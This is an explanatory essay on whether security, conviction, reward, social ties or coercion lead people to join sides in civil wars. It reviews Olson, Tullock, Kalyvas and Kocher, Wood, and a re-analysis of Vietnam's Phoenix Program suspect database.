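# Security versus conviction as motives for joining sides in civil wars

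## What it means to join a side, and why it needs explaining

A civil war is an armed conflict within a state between its government and at least one organised group. Blattman and Miguel (2010), in *Civil War*, a review of the economic research, found that a third of all nations had experienced one in the previous half-century, counting only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a single year. With a threshold of 25 deaths, the share rises above half. Since the Second World War, the usual form has been the insurgency, in which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases and rely on the people around them for food, shelter, information and recruits. Joining a side in such a war means knowingly helping an armed group in any way, from carrying food or messages to fighting full time.

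It is hard to say why anyone joins a side in a civil war. A person who joins may die, while the goals rebels usually say they are fighting for, such as land reform or independence, would benefit everyone if achieved, including people who did nothing to help.

Suppose 200 families in a village rent their fields from one landowner. Rebels in the hills promise to end the rents, which would leave each family ten sacks of rice a year better off, and every family wants them to win. A young farmer considers joining them. If the rebels win, his family's rent ends whether or not he fights. If they lose, one more fighter would hardly have made a difference. Even if his joining raised their chance of victory by one in ten thousand, which is a generous estimate, that would be worth only a thousandth of a sack a year to him, and he would run a real risk of dying. So he stays home and hopes that others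 will go. If the other 199 families reason the same way, the rents remain.

Economists call it a collective action problem when everyone gains if a shared aim succeeds, but each person does better by leaving the effort and risk to others. Someone who stays out while hoping to share the benefit that others fight for is free riding. Olson (1965) gave the argument its general form in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He was an economist writing mostly about trade unions and lobbies, and he argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless something forces them to or rewards them individually for it, even when they agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. He applied this to revolutions too, arguing that a worker who would gain from a workers' government still has no good self-interested reason to risk his life for one. Six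 years later, Gordon Tullock put the would-be revolutionary's choice into an equation.

Olson's solution is the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person takes part. The rebels above the village could give plots from the landowner's estate only to families that send a son, or burn the barns of families that refuse. Under Olson's definition, the incentive must be worth more to the person than his share of the burden. That share is the dues in a trade union but may be his life in a rebellion, so a sufficient reward has to be large and a sufficient threat severe. Social incentives can take less to provide. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, counted social pressure and social rewards as selective incentives in small groups, and sometimes in large organisations made up of many small ones. If the young farmer's cousins have already gone, his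 standing with them may depend on whether he follows.

Two assumptions behind this argument are doubtful in war. The first is that staying at home carries little risk. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, point out that free riding tempts people only if joining is more dangerous than staying out. An army that shells every village near a rebel camp can make staying out as dangerous as joining, or more so. On their account, some people join to manage risk. They also observe that public order is itself a shared good, so people who stay quietly at home contribute to it. The second assumption is that people count only what comes to them personally. Olson knew that altruists might act for the common good without any incentive, but thought the possibility "usually of no practical importance". He also said that his theory was not much use for studying religious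 and communal groups, which many rebel movements resemble more than they resemble a farm lobby.

### Forms of joining

Full-time fighters are the most visible people in a civil war but usually a small fraction of those who help a side. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter on how civilians come to help armed groups, quotes an IRA man who said that in Northern Ireland his comrades carried the guns and planted the bombs, while the community fed them, hid them and looked away. Below the fighters are part-time helpers, such as couriers and lookouts, and below them are people who supply food, money or a bed. Informers also help, although they work alone and in secret, and very few are needed. In hamlets that the South Vietnamese government controlled, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, were satisfied with one or two informers.

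Keeping silent about rebels one has seen falls just short of joining them. Armed groups want at least this silence from everyone, and people keep it out of sympathy, fear, or both.

Governments also recruit. Turkey kept a militia of 95,000 in its Kurdish areas and paid each man $115 a month. In Guatemala the army set up village patrols against the guerrillas. These men also took a side, and their reasons need explaining as much as the rebels' do. Kalyvas judges that ideology motivates them less than it does rebels, and that revenge may motivate them more.

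People slide from one form of involvement to another, sometimes without choosing to. Kalyvas retells the story of a Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in the war between the left-wing Sandinista government and the rebels known as contras. He met some contras by chance in the forest and gave them food. He drifted into being their courier and came under pressure from both state security and the contras. In 1983, two years after he started as a courier, he became a full-time combatant. Asking why he decided to join would assume a decision he may never have made.

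The number of joiners to explain also depends on how a researcher defines joining. During Lebanon's fifteen-year war, 90,000 to 100,000 people, close to 3 per cent of the population, belonged to a militia at some point. If joining includes all active support for a faction, the share rises to at most just under 20 per cent. Students of rebellion sometimes cite a "five percent rule" for active and militant supporters, though in the parts of El Salvador that Elisabeth Wood studied, about a third of the peasants who had not fled backed the insurgents.

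### What people feel and what they do

The word "support" is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean an attitude (wanting one side to win) or behaviour (doing something that helps it). Kalyvas argues that civil war makes the two diverge, and borrows an example from Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam. A rice farmer there could sit under a banner at a midnight rally, playing the outraged peasant while a communist organiser watched, and the next morning send his children to the new government school and vote under the eye of the government's hamlet chief. The local Vietcong would report that 90 per cent of the villagers supported the revolution. The village chief would report that more than 95 per cent had voted, almost all for anti-communist candidates. Both reports could be accurate about what the villagers had done, but neither would show which side they wanted to win.

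Better evidence on attitudes sometimes turns up by accident. In December 1943, censors for the Vichy regime, which governed France in collaboration with Germany, opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 sympathetic. The letters contradict what observers at the time assumed about French opinion, though some writers may have guessed that a censor would read them. In Greece, communist rebels kidnapped the BBC correspondent Kenneth Matthews in 1948. He came back from territory they administered effectively and said he doubted that more than 1 per cent of the people there really favoured them.

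People can also support a side without helping it. A young farmer who wants the rebels to win but stays in his field is a free rider. A cause's popularity therefore does not show that people will fight for it, nor does their help show that they believed in it.

### Five motives

Kalyvas mentions one author who lists five kinds of reasons for joining, a pair who list eight, and another who lists twenty-seven. Five broad kinds cover most of the cases debated in the rest of the literature.

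People join for security when joining seems safer than staying out. A guerrilla who fought the American occupation of the Dominican Republic said that after a Marine captain threatened his life, he saw no option but to flee into the hills. Conviction includes grievance, moral outrage, belief and pride, whether or not joining brings material reward or safety. A Chinese peasant said he chose the Communists because a government officer had kicked over his basket of melons and scolded him for selling them. Conviction also includes revenge for a murdered brother and what Wood calls pleasure in agency, the pride people take in asserting their own interests after long subordination. Material reward means pay, loot, land or lower taxes. Two men who had served in the pro-Israeli South Lebanese Army said that they were poor and that the army was the only work. Social ties draw people in through family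 and friends. The historian Peter Hart found from IRA unit rolls for 1916 to 1923 that brothers made up between 37 and 58 per cent of the battalions he examined. Coercion covers conscription, abduction and threats by the recruiting side. By one estimate, after the spring of 1942 at least 80 per cent of Soviet partisans joined unwillingly or because they had no alternative.

The categories overlap, security and coercion most of all, because both involve fear. The useful test is whether the danger comes from the side doing the recruiting. A Kurdish village guard in Turkey said that the homes of men who declined the government's offer were burned, and if the people making the offer burned them, that is coercion. The Guatemalan patrols are a borderline case. Men joined them to protect their families from army massacres, which contact with the guerrillas could set off, but the army itself wanted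 the patrols. Some reasons, such as curiosity, the wish for adventure and the status that comes with a gun, fit none of the five categories very well.

Four of the five motives fit easily into Olson's scheme. Pay, protection, a family's approval and a threat can all act as selective incentives because they reach the individual who joins or refuses. Blattman and Miguel list physical protection alongside wages and loot. Conviction is harder to fit, but economists can include it by treating the satisfaction of fighting injustice as a good that a person consumes by fighting. Blattman and Miguel call this convenient but doubt that such models capture the complexity of people's motives.

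One person can have several motives at once. The historian Paul Jankowski studied men from Marseille who joined the French Waffen-SS during the German occupation, using written records from the time, which is rare. He estimated that as many as 80 per cent had mixed motives. One recruit signed up after he gambled away his week's pay and his mother told him to recover the money or go and live with his father. Motives also change after people join. In the Guatemalan town of Cotzal, a patrol that nobody had wanted later became a source of solidarity among its members, so a man's reasons for staying may be a poor guide to why he joined.

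Kalyvas concludes from this that the search for one overriding motive is probably hopeless, and that students of violence do better to set the question aside. He is right if the motive must hold for all people and places. But we can still ask which motive is decisive for more people under which conditions, and to answer that we need to know which people we mean.

### Those who start and those who follow

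The people who start a rebellion differ from the many who join it later. Kalyvas and Kocher call them first movers and late joiners, and their argument concerns the late joiners. They describe first movers as strongly motivated people who accept high risks. Such people are common, in their view, but most of their rebellions fail because too few others follow. The Michigan Militia, an American anti-government group, never had more than a handful of part-time volunteers, while the FARC in Colombia grew to about 12,000. Successful insurgencies can also start small. Bosnia and Herzegovina had 830 Communists when the Axis powers invaded in April 1941, and the partisan movement they led became very effective there.

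Founders and later recruits face different choices. At the start of a war, the army is not yet burning villages, so staying at home is fairly safe, and the rebels have little protection or money to offer. Founders are therefore hardly likely to rebel for security, but they may do so out of conviction. Olson himself remarked that Marxist revolutions had been the work of small conspiratorial elites who relied on a committed, self-sacrificing minority. A year or two into the fighting, motives may be quite different. The anthropologist David Stoll, writing about Guatemala, argued that violence by both sides can then become the most important factor in recruitment, and that people may join less for the movement's ideals than to save their lives.

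Much of the apparent disagreement over motives arises because scholars study people who joined at different stages of a war. A scholar who studies founders will tend to find belief, while one who studies villagers in the third year of a war will tend to find fear, and both can be right. But some people join new groups for safety too. Primo Levi, who helped to set up a partisan band in the Italian mountains, recalled that from the start it lacked capable men and drew a crowd of outcasts in search of weapons or "merely of protection, a hiding place, a fire, a pair of shoes". Government militias may also depart from the pattern, because the state takes on much of the burden of forming them, so their first recruits may run less risk than the first rebels do.

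Even when researchers study the right group, they cannot observe motives directly. Someone who carries a sack of rice to a camp may do so out of sympathy or fear, because a cousin asked, or because they were promised land. On a larger scale, Blattman and Miguel note that a link between inequality and war could arise because poor people want the wealth or because they are angry about it. People who joined explain their choice afterwards, when their memories have faded. Hart's IRA veterans, for example, could rarely say exactly when or how they had joined. Kalyvas also warns that "I had no choice" may be the most convenient explanation.

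## Models of the choice: danger, reward and conviction

Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so theorists have mostly modeled the choice of whether to join. Their models compare what a person stands to gain and lose by joining with what that person stands to gain and lose by staying out. The main models make similar calculations but differ over the size of a few quantities, above all the danger of staying at home and the value people place on acting for a cause.

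### Tullock's equation

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, turned Olson's argument about free riding into a comparison of two payoffs. Someone who stays out still gets the shared benefit of a rebel victory if the rebels win without him:

Staying out = p × G

Here p is the chance that the rebels win without his help, and G is what their victory would be worth to him. For the young farmer in the rented village, G is ten sacks of rice a year. Someone who joins faces a longer sum. The letters below are simpler than Tullock's own, but the terms are his:

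Joining = (p + Δ) × (G + R) − (1 − p − Δ) × P − w × J + E

- Δ is the amount by which his joining raises the rebels' chance of winning.
- R is his private reward if they win, such as a plot of land or a government post.
- P is the penalty the government imposes on him if they lose.
- w is his chance of injury or death in the fighting, and J is how much that would cost him.
- E is the entertainment value of taking part.

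Subtracting the first payoff from the second gives what he gains by joining:

Gain from joining = Δ × G + (p + Δ) × R − (1 − p − Δ) × P − w × J + E

The term p × G has dropped out, because he gets it whether or not he joins. All that remains of the rebellion's purpose is Δ × G. For the farmer, that is still only a thousandth of a sack. If the landowner doubled the rent, and so doubled what victory was worth, it would be two thousandths. Treating Δ as zero leaves:

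Gain from joining ≈ p × R − (1 − p) × P − w × J + E

Because G no longer appears, the injustice that rebels say they are fighting hardly affects whether a self-interested person fights. This is the paradox in Tullock's title.

Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, a review of fifty years of this literature, show why Δ is so small by deriving the result from three situations. If the rebels will win easily, a joiner bears the burden of fighting and gets nothing that his neighbour at home does not also get. If they will lose easily, he bears that burden for nothing. His choice brings victory only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more person decides the outcome. His gain is therefore the value of victory times the probability of that exact balance, minus the burden of fighting. In a war with thousands of fighters, that probability is close to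 zero.

Several things follow from the short version of the equation. Harsher repression should reduce joining, since it raises P or w and nothing on the other side of the sum rises with it. The equation also covers people who fight for the government, for whom Tullock wrote a matching sum. Let D be the reward the government gives its defenders if it survives, and S the penalty that victorious rebels impose on them. A defender's gain is then roughly (1 − p) × D − p × S − w × J + E. Tullock gave both sides the same chance of injury, so if fighting is equally entertaining on either side, those terms cancel when a person compares the two. He does better with the rebels when

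p × (R + S) > (1 − p) × (P + D)

If both sides reward and punish equally, someone who weighs only rewards and punishments should prefer the rebels only if they are more likely than not to win. He backs the likely winner, whatever he thinks of the cause.

Tullock also thought historians write so much about G because they ignore the rewards and punishments of the people they study. A historian ignores these because "They are costs and benefits for other people, not for him" (quoted in Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton, 2023, *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*).

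### How large is the entertainment term?

Much of the later disagreement is about E. Tullock granted that people take risks "for the fun of it, but not very severe ones". On that view, E might lead someone to join a demonstration but not a guerrilla camp, where w × J is large. According to Courtois and colleagues, the economist Morris Silver widened the term in 1974 to "psychic income", which included a person's sense of duty to class, country or God, along with any taste for conspiracy and adventure. With Silver's change, E can include most of what conviction covers.

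This rescues the equation, but if E can be any size, the equation fits any decision to join or refuse. A theorist who infers a large E from the fact that someone joined has not explained why they joined. The term becomes useful only when it depends on something a researcher can observe separately, such as whether soldiers killed a member of the person's family.

Tullock believed that private interest drove participation. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, explains that Tullock expected dictators to fall to people close to them and regarded mass risings as largely a myth. The equation fits a general who commands the capital's garrison much better than it fits the farmer, because the general's Δ is well above zero and his R may be the presidency.

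Dempster and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Russia in 1917. Government debt had fallen relative to national income between 1894 and 1913, and income inequality was middling for the period, so in those respects conditions were improving as the revolution approached. They argue that reform had enlarged a middle class with the skills to run a state and little accumulated wealth to lose. They acknowledge that they weigh these factors by narrative because they lack usable data series. The argument weakens the idea that worsening poverty caused the revolution, although the war that they treat as critical made life worse for nearly everyone. It is much less informative about what individual revolutionaries wanted.

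Some evidence about leaders also fits poorly with reward as a motive. In January 1917 Lenin told young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Courtois and colleagues mention this alongside Daniel Ortega, who doubted days before the Sandinista victory of 1979 that he would survive to see it. A speech is poor evidence of motive, but someone who expects to die before the victory can't expect much reward (R) from it.

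### Rewards, and who provides them

Most villagers who carry food to guerrillas will never hold office, so private gain can explain their help only if someone offers them smaller rewards. The best-known account of how this happens is Samuel Popkin's 1979 study of Vietnamese peasants under French rule. As Courtois and colleagues summarise it, organisers from the Catholic Church, two religious sects and the communist-led Viet Minh helped only the peasants who joined them, supporting them in court against landlords, dealing with officials for them and getting their rents reduced.

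Popkin supported the argument by comparing two famines. In 1930 and 1931 peasants in two central provinces revolted during a famine. A worse famine had killed thirty thousand people in the same area at the turn of the century without causing widespread protest. Popkin attributed the difference to organisation, since by 1930 there were more than three hundred Communists there. The two episodes were three decades apart and must have differed in other ways as well, but the comparison shows that misery alone had not been enough to cause a revolt.

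Popkin's explanation for the Viet Minh's success over its rivals fits the reward model less well. The Viet Minh recruited more people, he wrote, because it convinced them that their contributions would do the most good there. A pure free rider would care only about what he got in return for his own contribution, so Popkin's peasants seem to have put some weight on the shared aim.

The reward model also leaves open who rewards the first organisers, who face hardship and repression before there is an organisation to hand out favours. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox and credit the underlying criticism to Jon Elster. One reply is that leaders earn prestige and influence that later members don't. Courtois and colleagues accept that leaders may benefit from leading, but find no good account of how someone gets from organising a protest to heading an organisation. Threats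 don't explain the first organisers either, because someone has to build the group that makes them. Courtois and colleagues add that scholars have given penalties little attention, and that nobody has worked out when a group does better to coerce people than to pay them. Jeremy Weinstein argued that payment affects the kind of recruit a group attracts as well as the number.

### Danger on both sides of the choice

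In Tullock's equation, a person who stays out runs no risk. Kalyvas and Kocher object to this omission and keep almost everything else. The people in their argument are still self-interested, and a rebel victory still benefits everyone. Let v be the chance of injury or death for someone who stays at home. The equation becomes:

Gain from joining ≈ p × R − (1 − p) × P − (w − v) × J + E

The two dangers now affect the choice only through their difference, w − v. A w of one in ten is a strong reason to stay home if v is one in a thousand, but no reason to if v is also one in ten. P may also shrink if a victorious army punishes whole villages rather than just the people who helped the rebels.

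The size of v depends on how the war is fought. In a conventional war, civilians can move away from the front lines, where soldiers face the greatest danger. Guerrillas live among civilians, and the soldiers hunting them often cannot tell the two apart. John Kerry, who served in Vietnam as an American officer, recalled that there was "no way to tell who was who". An army in that position may choose its victims by village, ethnic group, sex or age, so staying out of the rebellion offers no safety, while the rebels may be able to offer some.

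Kalyvas and Kocher go further and argue that people who stay out may be in more danger than rebels even when an army tries to find the guilty. The army's information is poor, partly because some people denounce neighbours out of malice, so any list of suspects mixes rebels with people who have done nothing. The rebels' organisation warns them of raids, hides them in safe houses and bunkers, stores food for them and trains them to evade capture. Innocent suspects have none of this help and may see no reason to run. A Greek man remembered warning several suspected communists that the Germans were about to raid. The active communists escaped. One man had left the party and taken no part in clandestine work, so he stayed at home, and the Germans arrested and executed him.

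The massacre at El Mozote in El Salvador followed a similar pattern. About 70 per cent of the village's pre-war inhabitants had already left, and several dozen of those had joined the guerrillas or backed the government. The army killed the people who remained, who were the least politically committed, according to the anthropologist Leigh Binford. Individual cases can easily be chosen to fit the argument, but Kalyvas and Kocher also found support for it in wartime records from Vietnam and Greece.

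People may also join a side to escape dangers other than death. In occupied France, recruitment to the rural resistance rose sharply after the Germans began conscripting Frenchmen to work in Germany. Many of the recruits had not considered joining before.

Scholars have described the relation between repression and rebellion in three ways. In Tullock's equation, more repression means fewer rebels. Others expect protest to peak at moderate repression, and still others expect it to fall at moderate repression and rise again when repression is severe. Cross-country studies give this last view some support, though the results are inconclusive. Its defenders usually attribute the rise to resentment. Kalyvas and Kocher argue instead that severe repression reaches so many bystanders that staying out loses its advantage.

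### If the risks are equal, or worse outside

If v equals w, the danger term disappears, and rebels no longer need a reward large enough to make up for it. Almost anything can then decide the choice, such as a grudge against an officer, a cousin's invitation or boredom. Kalyvas and Kocher observe that this gives theories of grievance a foundation they had lacked, since moral outrage no longer has to outweigh a serious risk of death. But equal danger fits trivial motives just as well, because it shows only that joining doesn't require a strong motive.

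If v is greater than w, self-interest alone gives a reason to join, and the question is why not everyone does. One answer Kalyvas and Kocher suggest is that armed groups may turn volunteers away. This should be common where staying out is more dangerous than joining, and a group with few rifles and little food has obvious reasons to do it.

Their other answer is that protection reaches only some people. Economists call a benefit a club good if a group can share it among its members and keep others out. Guerrillas can warn, hide and feed the people and villages that help them and leave the rest exposed. The Vietcong punished people who evaded its taxes by making them stay in hamlets that government artillery was shelling, so the shelling in effect enforced the taxes. Such protection is a selective incentive that is unusually easy for rebels to provide, since the government creates the danger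 that makes it valuable. If carrying food is enough to get a warning before a raid, this may also help explain why many people assist rebels part-time and so few fight.

Some rebels will therefore welcome reprisals or try to provoke them, as several observers have reported. But indiscriminate violence leads people to join the rebels only if the rebels can protect them afterwards. Where the rebels are weak, Kalyvas and Kocher expect civilians to flee, as they did in Darfur, or to go over to the government, as many did in Guatemala, Peru and Chechnya.

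Kalyvas and Kocher's claim excludes founders and covers only wars that rebels fight as guerrillas, not conventional wars such as the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939. They do not offer a general theory of recruitment or claim that violence always makes the two risks equal. Their evidence is not enough to establish whether equal danger or greater danger outside is more common. They expect a good deal of variation between wars and from place to place within a war.

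Their comparison mentions only in passing that people under threat can also leave, as most of El Mozote's people did. Greater danger at home explains why someone abandons his house, but it explains joining only if the rebels are a better refuge than the nearest town or border. Even if joining and staying are equally dangerous, joining has other drawbacks, such as leaving a harvest in the field.

### Wood's model

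Wood (2003), in *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, answers the free-rider problem differently. She concluded from interviews with peasants that those who supplied the guerrillas with tortillas and information risked death, yet stood to gain no more than neighbours who did not. Kalyvas and Kocher argue that her evidence shows being a poor farmer in El Salvador was very dangerous, but not that farmers who helped the insurgents were in more danger than those who didn't. If both groups were in about the same danger, conviction had less risk to outweigh than Wood supposes, though it could still explain why about a third of the peasants helped and the rest did not.

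Wood set out her explanation formally in an appendix to the book. Land and other material gains play no part in the choice because people who stay out get them too, so they cancel for the same reason that p × G did in Tullock's equation. Three benefits remain that come only to people who act. The first is the moral worth of taking part, which for many came from a version of Catholic teaching that demanded justice for the poor. The second, defiance, is the worth of refusing to submit to people who have done one wrong, and it doesn't depend on winning. The third, pleasure in agency, depends on success and therefore on how many others take part. A farmer who occupies an estate alone will soon be in prison, but with two hundred others he may help to change who runs the district. He can take pride in that even though his own contribution made almost no difference to the outcome.

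The number of participants matters on the cost side as well, because action becomes less dangerous as more people join. Her reasoning comes down to one line:

Gain from joining = M + D + A(n) − C(n)

M is the moral worth of taking part, D is defiance (above, D stood for the defender's reward), and A(n) is the pleasure in agency when a share n of the neighbours take part. C(n) is the expected cost in violence, which falls as n rises. For a given n, C(n) is higher when people expect a more violent government response.

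For some people, M and D are large enough to exceed the cost even if nobody else acts. Taking part is then a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. Olson had allowed for something similar, in cases where one member of a group gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. Others will act only if enough of their neighbours do, a situation called an assurance game. Each of them does best by acting if they expect the others to act and by staying home if they expect the others to stay home. Either outcome can sustain itself, so the same village with the same convictions could end up in either. There may also be people whose costs exceed their benefits however many others join.

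An invented example shows how the village could go either way. For most of the 200 families, M and D together are worth 20 sacks of rice. As n rises from nobody to everyone, pleasure in agency rises steadily from 0 to 80 sacks and the expected cost falls steadily from 80 to 40. If a quarter of the village is taking part, joining brings benefits of 40 against a cost of 70, so the families already in will start to drop out. If three-quarters are taking part, it brings 80 against 50, and the rest will join. The tipping point is half. Twenty families with much stronger beliefs might act from the start, but they would not get the village past that point on their own.

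Suppose soldiers kill several villagers. Outrage raises D by 30 sacks for everyone, which lowers the tipping point from a half to a quarter. If the killing also raises the expected cost of taking part by 30, the tipping point returns to a half. In Wood's model, government violence can therefore increase or reduce support, depending on whether it produces more outrage or more fear. That depends partly on how the violence changes the risk of joining relative to staying out. If the soldiers killed people who had taken no part, joining has become no more dangerous compared with staying out, so only the outrage affects the choice.

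Apolte finds a similar tipping point in a model of uprisings against dictators, which he uses to compare benefits that people get from revolting itself with rewards that come only after victory. People revolt when the benefit exceeds the punishment they expect. The government can punish them only if it survives, and everyone thinks its survival less likely the more people revolt. Suppose its chance of survival is 90 per cent when nobody revolts, and the benefit is worth about two-thirds of the punishment as the boldest person feels it. Revolt then spreads once people expect more than half of the group to join if the benefit comes from the act itself, or about 68 per cent if it comes only with victory.

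So conviction can tip a group into revolt sooner than a promise of later reward of the same size. But Apolte thinks promised rewards are usually larger, which would tend to offset the difference. He also considers the value people get from rebelling itself to be volatile and only loosely related to how badly a government behaves. He therefore agrees with Tullock that people's deprivation has no consistent relation to how likely they are to overthrow their rulers. Like Tullock's equation, his model assumes that people who stay loyal face no danger. That may be reasonable for a capital city during a week of demonstrations, but it is hard to accept for a village between two armies.

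### One farmer's choice, with numbers

A simple example, in which the young farmer considers only one year and a few factors, shows the effect of relative risk. All the figures are invented, including the risks. He counts death as equal to losing 1,000 sacks of his crop. If he joins, he loses 15 sacks of his harvest and receives food worth 5, a net loss of 10. Nobody has promised him land.

| Situation | Risk of death at home | Risk with the rebels | Cost of staying | Cost of joining |
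|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reprisals | 0.5% | 5% | 5 sacks | 60 sacks |
| Army shells the whole area | 12% | 6% | 120 sacks | 70 sacks |
| Army finds and kills only helpers | 0.5% | 15% | 5 sacks | 160 sacks |
| Equal danger | 6% | 6% | 60 sacks | 70 sacks |

Before the reprisals, he is better off at home by 55 sacks. When the army begins to shell the villages, his risk at home rises to 12 per cent, while the rebels, who have lookouts and dugouts, lose 6 per cent of their people in a year. Joining is more dangerous than it was, but it is now the better choice by 50 sacks because staying has become much worse. If the army could identify the rebels' helpers and leave everyone else alone, he would stay at home, as Tullock expected, and by an even larger margin than before the reprisals.

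Suppose he could also walk to a town, where his risk would be 1 per cent and he would lose 45 sacks of his harvest. Counting the risk, his total loss would be equivalent to 55 sacks, less than if he joined. He therefore becomes a refugee while the army is shelling the area and the road is open.

Suppose he also has a conviction. Soldiers have beaten his father, and for that reason alone helping the rebels is worth 25 sacks to him. Before the reprisals, this does not change his choice, because he would need more than 55. Once the danger is equal on both sides, he is only 10 sacks short, so the 25 are enough to make him help. A neighbour with the same land and risks but no such grievance stays at home. Conviction explains the difference between them, though it was just as strong before the reprisals, when it had no effect.

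Conviction can also matter during shelling. With his grievance counted, the farmer loses the equivalent of 45 sacks by joining the rebels, 55 by going to the town and 120 by staying. Fear makes him leave home, and conviction makes him choose the rebels over the town. He could truthfully tell an interviewer that he joined for safety or for his father.

Motives are hard to infer from recruitment figures. If a hundred men join the rebels in the month after an army massacre, their choice could be explained by the greater danger of staying out, as in the relative-risk argument, or by growing outrage, as in Wood's model. The two predict different behavior when the army offers protection. A man who wants only to survive should join the army's militia if that is safer, but a man who joined the rebels because soldiers beat his father should be much less likely to switch.

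## Casualty records: was it safer to join than to stay out?

Safety can explain why people join a side only if staying out was about as dangerous as joining, or more so. Checking this for a particular war requires death rates for both joiners and non-joiners from the same place and period. Such pairs are rare because rebels hide who belongs to them and lists of the dead often don't say who was a fighter. Kalyvas and Kocher thought some comparison was possible for two wars. For South Vietnam, they used a government database of suspected Vietcong agents, and for the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, they used a count of the people killed in one year of fighting.

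The data cannot support the Vietnamese result, though it is more dramatic than the Greek one. The Greek result is better supported and suggests that fighters and civilian men died at about the same rate, but it depends on only 34 dead fighters and on guesses about how many men there were.

### The Phoenix files

In 1968 the United States and South Vietnam set up the Phoenix Program to pool what police, militia and army units knew about the Vietcong's clandestine members. It aimed to "neutralize" these people by killing them, capturing them or getting them to defect. They included organisers, tax collectors and couriers, and most were not full-time fighters. Officials entered suspects in a computer database, which listed 73,697 people when the program ended. Government forces had killed 15,438 of them, about 21 per cent.

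From the beginning of 1971, officials also marked a suspect "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one source they considered irrefutable, had identified the person as an agent. Kalyvas and Kocher compared what had happened to confirmed and unconfirmed suspects by the time the database closed.

| Fate | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 366 (4.5%) | 10,341 (20.3%) |
| Captured | 109 (1.3%) | 16,392 (32.2%) |
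| Defected | 17 (0.2%) | 7,801 (15.3%) |
| Still at large | 7,587 (93.9%) | 16,355 (32.1%) |
| Total | 8,079 | 50,889 |

The government seems to have done worst at catching the people it had the most evidence against, the opposite of what one would expect. Kalyvas and Kocher saw this as support for their argument that rebels escape raids more easily than innocent suspects do, because the rebel organisation warns and hides its members. The table would look much like this if nearly all the confirmed suspects were real agents and many of the unconfirmed ones were innocent people sitting at home. Hardly any confirmed suspects defected, which also fits, since committed agents would be the least likely to do so.

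### From the table to 38 innocents for each agent

Nobody recorded which suspects really were agents, so Kalyvas and Kocher estimated it with a small model. They assumed that every suspect was either an agent or innocent, with nobody in between. Call the number of agents V and the number of innocents I, with a small c for confirmed suspects and a small u for unconfirmed ones. The totals in the table then give two equations:

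Vc + Ic = 8,079

Vu + Iu = 50,889

They also assumed that the government killed or captured a constant share of agents, a, and a constant share of innocents, b, whether or not it had confirmed them. It killed or captured 475 confirmed suspects and 26,733 unconfirmed ones, so:

a × Vc + b × Ic = 475

a × Vu + b × Iu = 26,733

Kalyvas and Kocher considered constant shares a cautious assumption, since the government presumably tried harder to find the people it suspected most.

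The last equation uses an odds ratio. For every unconfirmed suspect still at large, the government had killed or captured 1.63 others. For every confirmed suspect still at large, it had killed or captured only 0.063. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 26. Kalyvas and Kocher print 26.14, although the counts in their table give 26.11, a difference too small to matter. They assumed that the make-up of the two groups differed by the same factor, so that there were 26 times as many innocents per agent among the unconfirmed as among the confirmed:

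(Iu ÷ Vu) ÷ (Ic ÷ Vc) = 26.14

Five equations cannot determine six unknowns, so they had a computer find every whole-number solution with an odds ratio within 0.5 of 26.14. In a solution near the middle of the range, the government caught 1.2 per cent of agents and 86 per cent of innocents. Among confirmed suspects, it caught about 95 of 7,636 agents and 380 of 443 innocents, which add up to the required 475. Among unconfirmed suspects, it caught about 249 of 20,014 agents and 26,484 of 30,875 innocents.

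That middle solution has about 78 innocent people killed or captured for every agent. The solution most favourable to the program has 38, and the least favourable has only one agent among all 27,208 victims. For killings alone, the most favourable solution has 4.7 innocents for each agent and the middle one about 10. When Kalyvas and Kocher allowed the odds ratio to vary between about 21 and 31, the minimum of 38 fell to about 30, and the minimum of 4.7 for killings hardly changed.

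The model's result comes mostly from its assumption of constant shares. The government caught 5.9 per cent of confirmed suspects, so if agents were harder to catch than innocents, it caught at most 5.9 per cent of agents. But it caught 52.5 per cent of unconfirmed suspects, which is possible only if about half or more of them were innocent and the government caught a very large share of those innocents. Even without the odds-ratio assumption, the other four equations imply at least 12 or 13 innocents for each agent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gap between 5.9 and 52.5 per cent is real.

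### Two kinds of file

Kalyvas and Kocher considered other explanations for the gap. Senior agents might have been both easier to confirm and harder to catch, but the gap remained after they controlled for party membership and the level at which a suspect worked. Confirmation might also have taken time, so that the confirmed were simply those who had survived until a third source came forward. Kalyvas and Kocher could not rule this out, because they had no dates for when suspects entered the database or became confirmed. But they pointed out that captured people, who could be interrogated and whose files officials kept updating, were confirmed even less often than the dead. If time alone explained the gap, the monthly rates of killing and capture for confirmed and unconfirmed suspects should also have converged, but they stayed far apart.

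Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found a simpler explanation in coding instructions for the system that preceded this database. Officials used one worksheet to open files on suspects who were still at large, which accounted for 25,638 people. They used another for the remaining 48,074, whom government forces had already killed or captured, or who had already defected. Only the first worksheet recorded whether the evidence was confirmed. The original computer stored confirmation as a 1 or a 0, and whoever converted the data to a modern format turned every 0 into a "No". As a result, all 48,074 people on the second worksheet appeared as unconfirmed, although the database contained no judgement about the evidence against them.

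One of these people, To Van Xiem, joined the Viet Minh in 1950, became a full party member the next year and infiltrated South Vietnam in 1966. In March 1971, short of food and surrounded by government-held territory, he defected. The security forces had never heard of him and opened his file four days after he defected. His interrogation produced a thirty-page report that named 52 other people. In the converted data, he counts as an unconfirmed suspect.

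Kalyvas and Kocher had therefore compared people the government was still looking for with a group made up mostly of people it had already captured or killed, so naturally most of the first group were still free. Their two checks did not reveal the problem because officials added sentences and release dates to prisoners' files but did not mark them as confirmed, and because each month's newly dead and captured people also appeared in the data as unconfirmed.

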